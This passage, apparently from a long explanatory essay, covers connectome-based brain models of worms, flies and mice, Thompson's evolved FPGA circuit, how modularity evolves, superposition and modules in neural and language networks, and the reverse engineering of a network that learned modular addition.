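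The oldest connectome is that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Sceptics complain that there is "still no convincing digital worm", as Schons puts it in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. This seems to be partly because the worm's neurons also communicate through chemical signals that travel beyond the synapses, which a connectome does not show. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) attribute to these signals the experimental finding that anatomy alone did not predict well how activity spread through the worm.

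The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, the cluster of a few dozen neurons that Byrnes used as an example, raises the same difficulty. Shiu and colleagues conclude from studies of its wiring and the worm's that connections limit the possible mechanisms without determining which one an animal uses. One reason is that nervous systems contain neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond. In the two-neuron circuit, a neuromodulator that raised w from 0.5 to 2 would give it a memory without changing the wiring.

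### Maps of flies and mice

To map the fly's brain, researchers stained it with heavy metals, sliced it thinly and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the result. The map, published in 2024, has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 another team published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. That map has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

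People can form hypotheses by reading a wiring diagram. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, traced the connections of six types of cell in the fly's visual system and predicted that they respond to the orientation of what the fly sees, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. But the same diagram can support different conclusions. Analyses of paths through the fly's wiring find a short route between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) instead modelled how activity would change over time, and found many small circuits with little effect on one another. Stimulating neurons in living flies could show which description is more accurate.

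Only partial wiring maps exist for mammals. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The researchers had first recorded how some 75,000 of the neurons responded while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity in the same animal. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other. This general rule is useful, but it is far from explaining what the circuit computes.

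Mapping a whole mouse brain would be a much larger job. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, a 2021 critique of one proposal to do so, repeats the proposal's own comparison: if the worm's connectome were as long as an aeroplane seat is wide, the mouse's would stretch from Boston to Lisbon. The critique objects less to the scale of the project than to the proposers' apparent lack of interest in conceptual work, and the experience with the 6502 lends some support to that objection.

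### How a fly might see movement

The clearest success so far combined the wiring with knowledge of what the circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network in which each unit corresponds to a neuron in the parts of the fly's brain that detect motion. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This left 734 numbers to find, whereas a network without the measured wiring would have needed well over a million. They found these numbers by training the network to estimate movement in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

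The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier experimental studies. Some fly neurons respond when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experiments had established which change 32 types of neuron respond to, and the typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The single best network was right for 30. The networks also correctly identified the T4 and T5 types as the cells that respond to movement in a particular direction.

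The model suggests how one kind of T4 cell detects upward movement. The cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from a point higher up. Suppose, using made-up times, that a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two points, excitation takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, and inhibition takes 60. If the edge moves up, excitation arrives after 10 milliseconds and inhibition after 110, so the cell has time to respond. If the edge moves down, it passes the higher point first, both signals arrive after 60 milliseconds, and they cancel. This arrangement agrees with experiments on flies. Jonas and Kording could not get this kind of short explanation from the chip.

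The wiring and the task were both necessary. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full wiring but set the other parameters at random, the network still predicted the preferences for light and dark, but it predicted direction poorly. Even with both, the 50 trained networks differed in which direction this T4 cell preferred. In some it preferred upward movement, as it does in the fly, while in others it preferred downward movement or no direction. The average errors of these three groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the correct group was best by a very small margin. A single recording from a real T4 cell would show which group is correct, and would also determine what two of the cell types that feed into it must do.

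The approach may work less well in densely connected circuits. In a test on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, the researchers treated the connections between units as known but their strengths as unknown. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 in networks with a tenth of the possible connections, and 0.38 in networks with four-fifths of them. Adding estimates of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case.

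### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues did not train their model. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain, all with the same electrical properties. Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires when its inputs push it up to −45, and drifts back towards rest between inputs. They took the relative strength of each connection from the wiring, and used software that predicts which chemical a neuron releases to determine whether the connection excites or inhibits. They adjusted only one number, the effect per synapse.

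When they stimulated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's mouthparts. After they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. Of the 164 predictions they could test on real flies, 91% were right. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most of the tests came from a survey of 106 cell types, few of which move the mouthparts. The model got 101 of those right, but guessing "no" every time would have got 92 right. Without the survey, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for such a simple model.

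The simulation also helped explain some results. One group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna makes 78 synapses onto a neuron involved in grooming, yet the model predicted that the group would not activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, this is because the group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron. Nobody had yet tested this explanation in a fly. The model's failures came mainly from its simplifications. Every neuron in it is silent until something excites it, so it cannot show what happens when one neuron stops another from inhibiting a third. It also gave the wrong role to a neuron that seems to act through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

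### Brains in simulated bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a simulated body. Eon had connected the brain to the body using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington used the same technique to make a simulated fly body walk under the control of the worm's connectome. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports one neuroscientist's view that any random network trained this way might have produced a walking fly. Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy".

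This criticism applies to any simulation with a large trained part. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout of a trained controller, which needed less experience to learn to move a simulated body than networks with other layouts did. The wiring therefore seems to be a good starting point for learning to walk, but this does not establish how a fly walks. Demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games, which spread online after the release of the male fly's map, showed less. Mineault found that most of those with published code did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one admitted that it had learned a single level and did not work on others.

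Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did not train their model. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept Shiu's settings, and put the result in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off and the fly facing a slightly different way, it reached 2%. The behaviour therefore depended on both the actual wiring and continuous feedback from the senses.

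The wiring accounted for the fly's decision to approach food, but a rule that the researchers wrote by hand did the steering. The rule multiplied the difference in odour between left and right by one number from the simulated brain, which measured how strongly the brain favoured approach over avoidance. The number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with shuffled wiring. When the researchers removed the region that produces the number and fixed it at 1.44, the fly again found every source in a test arena.

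Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and seven met the criteria the researchers had set in advance. One that failed was an escape pathway that depends partly on an electrical synapse, a direct link between cells that the connectome does not include. The pathway worked when the researchers added the link by hand. In the simulated sense of smell, an odour activated 68% of the cells in one layer, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

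A model presented in November 2026 goes further in connecting the brain to the body. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a team including Mason McGill, who helped develop the fly vision model, linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the team prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Artificially activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forwards made it turn. Because the model relies on machine learning, repeating the test with shuffled wiring would help show how much of the result comes from the connectome.

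## Whether evolved and trained systems divide into parts

People can understand the 6502 processor because its designers gave the registers, adder and decoder separate jobs. A system is modular to the degree that it divides into parts people can study one at a time.

Modularity makes a system much easier to understand. A machine with ten dials, each with ten settings, has ten billion possible combinations. If the dials work independently, a person can learn everything about the machine by testing each dial's settings separately, for a total of 100 tests. If all the dials interact, the person may have to test every combination.

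Human designers depend on breaking a system into parts that they can understand individually, as Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. They limit how those parts interact, then do the same with larger parts. Natural selection and gradient descent work without anyone understanding the result, so neither has to produce separate parts.

### Thompson's circuit

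Thompson wanted to see what artificial evolution would produce without a designer's restrictions. He evolved circuits in a 10 by 10 corner of the cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. Each cell could connect to its four neighbours and compute a simple function of its inputs. A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit.

The circuit had to give a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this trivial, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. The chip's cells react within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

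Thompson started with 50 random strings. For each one, a computer configured the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. A string scored higher the more the average voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating strings, favoring high scorers. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

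None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Over about the next thousand generations, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500, it looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared about 600 generations later.

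The final circuit was full of feedback loops. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant 0 or 1 and left them that way if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and a few of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse, although that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

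The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved the best design to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there. A hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The design also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip. It worked over the range of about ten degrees that the population had experienced, but made mistakes when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. A complete diagram of the circuit therefore left out physical conditions that the circuit needed, much as a connectome leaves out neuromodulators.

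### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and colleagues later re-examined the circuit and explained more of it than its reputation suggests. They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and found that the circuit had three parts.

With some gates, one input has no effect when the other has a certain value. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Gates of this kind broke every feedback loop in two of the three parts within 20 nanoseconds of the tone's voltage going high, and those parts stopped changing. The third part held the output steady. The output could change only immediately after the voltage fell, and whether it did depended on how long the voltage had been high. That was 50 microseconds for the fast tone and 500 for the slow one.

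The circuit kept track of the length of a pulse even though nothing seemed to be happening inside it during the pulse. The researchers looked for hidden activity by monitoring the chip's power consumption, routing internal signals to the outside, and building a detector for very short pulses, but they found none. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

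The researchers worked out what happened after each pulse and simulated this stage successfully. One part of the circuit began to oscillate in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turned that brief difference into a steady output. This account also explained the unconnected cells, which lay along the signals' route between the parts and fine-tuned the delays. But the researchers could not say what physical effect set the starting state of the oscillation. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

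The partial explanation was still useful because it showed that almost everything in the circuit reset whenever the input went high. The researchers could therefore argue that the circuit was unlikely to fail after running normally for a long time, which no short test could have established.

Thompson's circuit is good evidence that selection can produce a mechanism that a wiring diagram doesn't show. It is weaker evidence that evolved systems have no parts, because the researchers found three parts with different roles. The circuit was also very unusual, and it evolved towards a single goal with nothing to encourage modularity.

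### Goals that change

Living things often look more modular than this. The online essay *Evolution of Modularity* points out that a protein's subunits can keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins, and that altering particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Yet simulated evolution usually produces systems that don't divide into clear parts. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suspected that this was because a simulation usually has one fixed goal, while natural environments keep changing.

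They tested this by evolving circuits made of NAND gates. One goal was to detect whether inputs x and y differed and inputs w and z also differed. The other was to detect whether at least one of these pairs differed. Both goals therefore require the same two comparisons. Under the first goal alone, evolution typically produced compact, tangled circuits, such as one with ten gates. When the goal switched every 20 generations, evolution typically produced modular circuits. One example with 11 gates had a module for each comparison and a third that combined their results. Rewiring a few connections was enough to switch it between goals.

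Changing the goal also made evolution faster, especially for hard problems. The speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal, so a problem that took ten times as long had about five times the speedup. Goals that changed at random, without shared subproblems, usually produced no modules.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain the effect using a system with two inputs and two outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Goal 1 is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The system is penalized in proportion to the sum of its squared weights.

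| System | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output copies its own input | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Each output averages both inputs | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

Under goal 1 alone, the averaging system is better because it is just as accurate as the modular system and uses half the resources. However, it fails completely at goal 2. When the goals alternate, only the modular system satisfies both, and evolution moves towards it.

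There is some evidence from nature that variable environments favour modularity. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, compared the chemical reaction networks of 117 species of bacteria. Species from more variable habitats had more modular networks, with a correlation of 0.63. However, their networks were also larger, and the correlation fell to 0.24 after adjusting for network size. The ranking of habitats was also partly subjective, and the most variable class, soil bacteria, had only three species.

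Two related species illustrate the idea. *E. coli* moves between animal guts and the outside world, and has separate pathways for making histidine and purines. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids, where conditions hardly change and it always has to make histidine. It has partly merged the two pathways and uses fewer enzymes.

### A cost on connections

Some biologists doubt that environments change in the right way often enough to explain most of the modularity in nature. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested a simpler explanation, based on the resources that connections need. An animal has to build and maintain its nerve fibres and supply the energy to send signals along them. A network with few long connections may turn out modular even if nothing selects for modules.

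They evolved small networks with an artificial retina of eight pixels. Each network had to report whether the left and right sides of the retina both showed an object, meaning any of a set of patterns. In one version, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced. In the other, the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections also counted against it, but only a quarter of the time. Each version had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, and the goal never changed.

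The researchers measured modularity with a score called Q, which is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For example, two triangles joined by one line have six of their seven connections inside a triangle. About half would fall there by chance, so Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. The typical network scored 0.42 when evolved with the connection cost and 0.18 when evolved without it.

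These modules also often matched the parts of the problem. With the cost, 56% of the runs produced a network that put the left and right inputs in different modules, and 39% produced one with a pair of units that perfectly computed the answers to the two halves of the question. Neither happened in any run without the cost. A person examining a network with such a pair could tell what each unit was for.

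The connection cost raised typical accuracy from 98% to 100%. When Clune and colleagues changed the task to reporting an object on *either* side, networks that had evolved with the connection cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. When they instead switched networks from the either-side task to the original one, adapting typically took 12 generations with the connection cost and 222.5 without it. They also found many non-modular networks that did the original task perfectly, which helps to explain why selection for accuracy alone did not produce modules.

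Whether a penalty favors modularity depends on what it penalizes. In the two-input example, a penalty on squared weights favors the averaging system, but a penalty on each connection would favor the modular system, which has two connections instead of four. Thompson's circuit evolved toward a fixed goal with no penalty on connections, so both explanations would predict that it wouldn't be modular.

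Modules may also help an animal to learn. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) simulated organisms that had to learn, over three years, which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter. A penalty on connections again produced more modular networks, which learned faster and forgot less of one season's lessons during the other. This was apparently because learning about winter foods mostly changed connections that the summer lessons did not use.

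These simulations don't establish how modules evolved in living things, and modules may have several causes. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* mentions that they may also arise as a side effect of accidents such as gene duplication. But the simulations do show that selection doesn't always produce tangled systems.

### Three features in two units

Training usually doesn't penalize a network for each connection it uses. The units in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things, and one likely reason is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks learn to do this when it improves their performance.

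Suppose a network has to pass three features, A, B and C, through two units and then recover them. It can represent each feature as a direction in a plane, where one unit's activity is the horizontal coordinate and the other's is the vertical one. The three directions can be 120 degrees apart:

- A is (1, 0)
- B is (−0.5, 0.87)
- C is (−0.5, −0.87)

To read out a feature, the network multiplies the two activities by that feature's coordinates and adds the results. If only A is present, with a value of 1, the readout for A is 1. The readouts for B and C are both −0.5, although neither is present. This interference does no harm if a rectifier follows and sets both readouts to zero. The trouble begins when several features are present together:

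| Features present | Readouts for A, B and C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network could instead give A and B a unit each and ignore C. Which is better depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each one is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has a value of 1. In the triangle, two features together give a total squared error of 0.5, and all three give an error of 3. The average error is therefore

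0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

A network that ignores C does best by always guessing p for it, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal when p is 1/3, and the triangle has the lower error when p is smaller. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, the triangle's error is 0.0165 and the other network's is 0.09. If each is present half the time, the errors are 0.5625 and 0.25, so superposition does worse.

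Elhage and colleagues saw similar changes in training. They gave networks two units in which to store five features of varying importance. When the features were nearly always present, a network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

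Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon interfere by about +0.31, and a rectifier doesn't remove positive values. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive interference as the harmful kind. A network can cancel small amounts of it with a negative bias.

Superposition makes ablation misleading. In the triangle, silencing the first unit removes A completely but also reduces the readouts for B and C from 1 to 0.75. An experimenter could reasonably call that unit "the A unit" but would be partly wrong. To study the features separately, researchers have to find their directions, which methods such as sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

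Real networks are much larger than these examples, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results would generalise. However, larger networks have more room for superposition, because the number of directions that interfere only slightly with each other grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Mixed units and separate functions

Neuroscientists have long known of cells that behave similarly. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of things, such as a particular picture at a particular stage of a task. Such neurons are common in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions.

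Mixed selectivity can be useful. Suppose a neuron must respond when exactly one of two signals, a and b, is on. No weighted sum of a and b, followed by a threshold, can do this. But if another neuron, m, has mixed selectivity and fires only when both signals are on, the sum a + b − 2m gives the right answer in all four cases. A brain in which every neuron responded to just one thing would need extra steps for problems like this.

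A network can have separate functions even when its individual units each contribute to several of them. Suppose one function needs the number a, another needs b, and one unit holds a + b while another holds a − b. If a is 6 and b is 2, the units hold 8 and 4. Setting the first unit to 0 ruins both functions, because the network then recovers a as 2 and b as −2. But an experimenter who knew the arrangement could remove a and leave b intact by setting the units to 2 and −2.

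In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for hidden separations of this kind. Their standard was a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs one function but not another, and a second kind of damage does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that had little in common, responding in the opposite direction to a signal and reporting which of two signals was stronger.

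The two tasks used largely different units in networks with one activation function, but most units served both tasks in networks with another, tanh. Saha and colleagues scored each attempt to separate the tasks, giving higher scores for selective damage and lower scores for damage to the wrong task. In the tanh network, silencing chosen units scored 0. Removing chosen directions of activity scored 0.37 if the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 if they did not. The tanh network therefore looks modular when researchers remove directions of activity, but not when they silence units.

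They found similar hidden separations between content and style in image networks, and between grammar and meaning in language models. That evidence is weaker because they tested only whether each set of directions could be used to find matching images or sentences, not whether removing that set impaired anything.

### Modules in language models

In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found units in language models that mattered especially for language, but their search for units specialised in reasoning had mixed results. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues made a much larger search, using 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people. Each kind corresponds to a different network of regions in the human brain.

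The researchers gave six models pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To quickly estimate each unit's importance, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that unit. They then listed the top 0.1% of units for each task.

The lists of units for two tasks of the same kind overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. When Han and colleagues disrupted the units on one task's list, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of different kinds. Disrupting language units caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, had separate units for language but did not have separate units for the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the modules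 reflect the ability to reason about a subject and not just the subject's vocabulary.

This is good evidence for partial specialisation, but the modules are far from separate. Lists chosen at random would overlap by at most about 0.1 per cent, so even tasks of different kinds shared many more units than chance would predict. Lists for tasks of the same kind still differed in most of their units. The match with the brain is also partly an assumption, because many of these tasks have not been tested in people.

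Some language models are divided into parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, 2026) tests whether experts specialize by subject, with one handling code, for example, and another handling French. The model tested was Command A+, which has 128 experts and 218 billion parameters. Salomone chose six families of experts and fixed his criteria in advance, then disabled each family to see what the model could no longer do.

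Only the family for Arabic passed the strict test. Three passed under a looser rule, but Spanish passed by only 0.002 and computer code missed by 0.009. When he applied the method to another model already known to have separate experts, it found them, so the test can detect modules. Dividing a network into parts evidently doesn't ensure that each part has its own function.

A change to training can help a model divide into parts. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained so that all the text in a document has to share one pool of experts. The experts came to specialise in subjects, though nobody had labelled the documents, and small groups of them still worked well after the researchers removed the others. Despite this modularity, the full model performed as well as an ordinary mixture of experts.

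### Brains and networks compared

People who have studied brains often say that brains are more modular than artificial networks. Their best evidence is anatomical. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, is in the same place and does much the same job across people, and even across species. Parts of the cortex specialise in faces, places or speech. The long-distance wiring is mostly in place before birth, so a function cannot easily move to the other side of the brain. But in an artificial network, a function may end up in different units each time someone trains the network.

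Evidence from brain injuries supports the same conclusion. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage, and at least one patient had great trouble recognising objects but recognised faces normally. Researchers found this double dissociation without having to search among directions of activity.

But not every function has its own region in the brain. Researchers have looked extensively for parts of the human language network that handle grammar but not meaning, and have not reliably found any. Some regions also have more flexible roles than a map of the adult brain suggests. Children who lose an entire hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop nearly normal abilities with the other one. Fixed wiring does not by itself prevent reorganisation, since most artificial networks learn only by changing the strengths of fixed connections.

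Keeping related neurons together saves wiring in the brain because, as Saha and colleagues point out, a circuit that needs only one function can connect to just the neurons that serve it. Units in an artificial network have no location, so grouping them doesn't shorten any connections. Han and colleagues argue that their models developed modules without the brain's need to save energy, perhaps because separate units protect one skill from interference by another. If so, the need to save wiring may better explain why the brain's modules occupy particular places than why they exist.

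The claim that brains are more modular is therefore well supported in the sense that related functions occupy particular places, but it is much less certain that brains separate their functions more completely. Han and colleagues measured individual units, whereas brain scans average over many neurons at each point, so a region that looks specialised may contain many neurons with mixed functions. To run a matching experiment, researchers would have to silence chosen neurons in a person during dozens of tasks, which nobody can do.

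## What full access to artificial networks has revealed

An experiment that is impossible on a person may take only an afternoon on an artificial network. Chris Olah listed six such advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) and urged researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible".

### Six advantages over neuroscience

Researchers can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of pictures, without noise, and return to the same units later. They also know every weight, whereas a connectome leaves out the strengths of connections. Convolutional image networks also have relatively few distinct units, because they reuse the same weights across a picture. Olah estimated that human V1 has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image network he had studied closely, have only about 1,000 distinct units, so a few people could examine all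 of them.

Researchers can also create a picture that a particular unit responds to strongly, by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's response. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, or just an ear or some fur. If the adjusted picture contains a complete head, with the ears and eyes in the right places, the unit probably detects heads. However, researchers usually constrain the picture to keep it easy to interpret, and the constraints affect what appears.

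Researchers can intervene precisely in artificial networks. They have removed trees and windows from generated pictures by switching off units, and have made a game-playing program unable to detect one enemy without harming its other skills. One group rewrote a large part of a network by hand and inserted it into the original. Researchers can also all study the same network. Olah and his colleagues all knew unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting neuron, and no other laboratory can study it.

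Olah had image networks in mind, and not all of the advantages carry over fully to language models. Researchers can still record activity, read the weights and intervene exactly. Weight sharing still helps in part, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, but a large model has far more distinct units than a few people could examine. Optimised stimuli work less well because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. Researchers therefore mostly search real text for passages that activate a unit. Outsiders can share identical copies only if the developer releases the weights. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that Anthropic released for tracing computations in models with public weights, which do not include its own Claude models.

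### A network that adds on a circle

The best test of what full access can achieve is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. If the numbers wrap at 113, 100 + 20 = 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

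From the weights and activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. To add a and b, it combines these values using school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

with a similar formula for the sine. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

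One circle would leave the network prone to mistakes. At frequency 14, adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of the way round, so adding 8 moves it 112/113 of the way, almost back to where it began. An answer that is 8 too high therefore scores nearly as well as the right one. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, which is roughly true, the scores would be:

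| Frequency | Right answer | Answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the activity of those 433 units with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output severely harmed performance, but removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

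The account also explained the grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed at each stage of training when restricted to the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes it memorised the examples. By 9,400 passes it had gradually built most of the circular method, but this progress did not show in its accuracy on new sums, which remained poor. Accuracy improved suddenly when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

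### Gaps in the explanation

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Later researchers found that there was more to explain.

Surprisingly, similar networks can learn different methods from the same data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "Clock" to the method described above. When they fixed the network's attention, which normally sets how much each input counts, the network learned another method, which they named the "Pizza". It also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives the sum, 4. The method fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10.

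The Pizza network compensated by using several circles, with different pairs opposite each other on each one. With one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. So even networks with nearly the same design, task and accuracy can work differently inside, as the two skull networks did. But the difference may depend partly on how the networks are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same algorithm when described more abstractly.

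There was also a gap in the middle of the mechanism. Researchers knew what went into the middle layer and what came out, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that they still treated the layer itself as a black box. Yip and colleagues opened it for Pizza networks. Each unit computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

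∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t).

ReLU is the rectifier, φ runs over a full circle, s is the angle of the midpoint and t is the angle of a possible answer. The term 2s on the right is the doubled angle used in the Pizza method. The same explanation held in another 150 networks. The researchers also used it to calculate a limit on the layer's error from the weights alone, without trying every sum.

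Researchers took longer to explain why training finds circles at all. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an account for two-layer networks in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Every frequency is faintly present in a unit's random starting weights, and the frequencies compete during training. The one that starts strongest and best aligned grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit. Individual units are noisy, but with enough of them the errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. This is a rare case in which researchers can explain both what particular weights do and how training produced them. Even so, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) describes the question of why training leads to these frequencies as not fully answered, partly because an earlier theory assumed their importance without explaining it.

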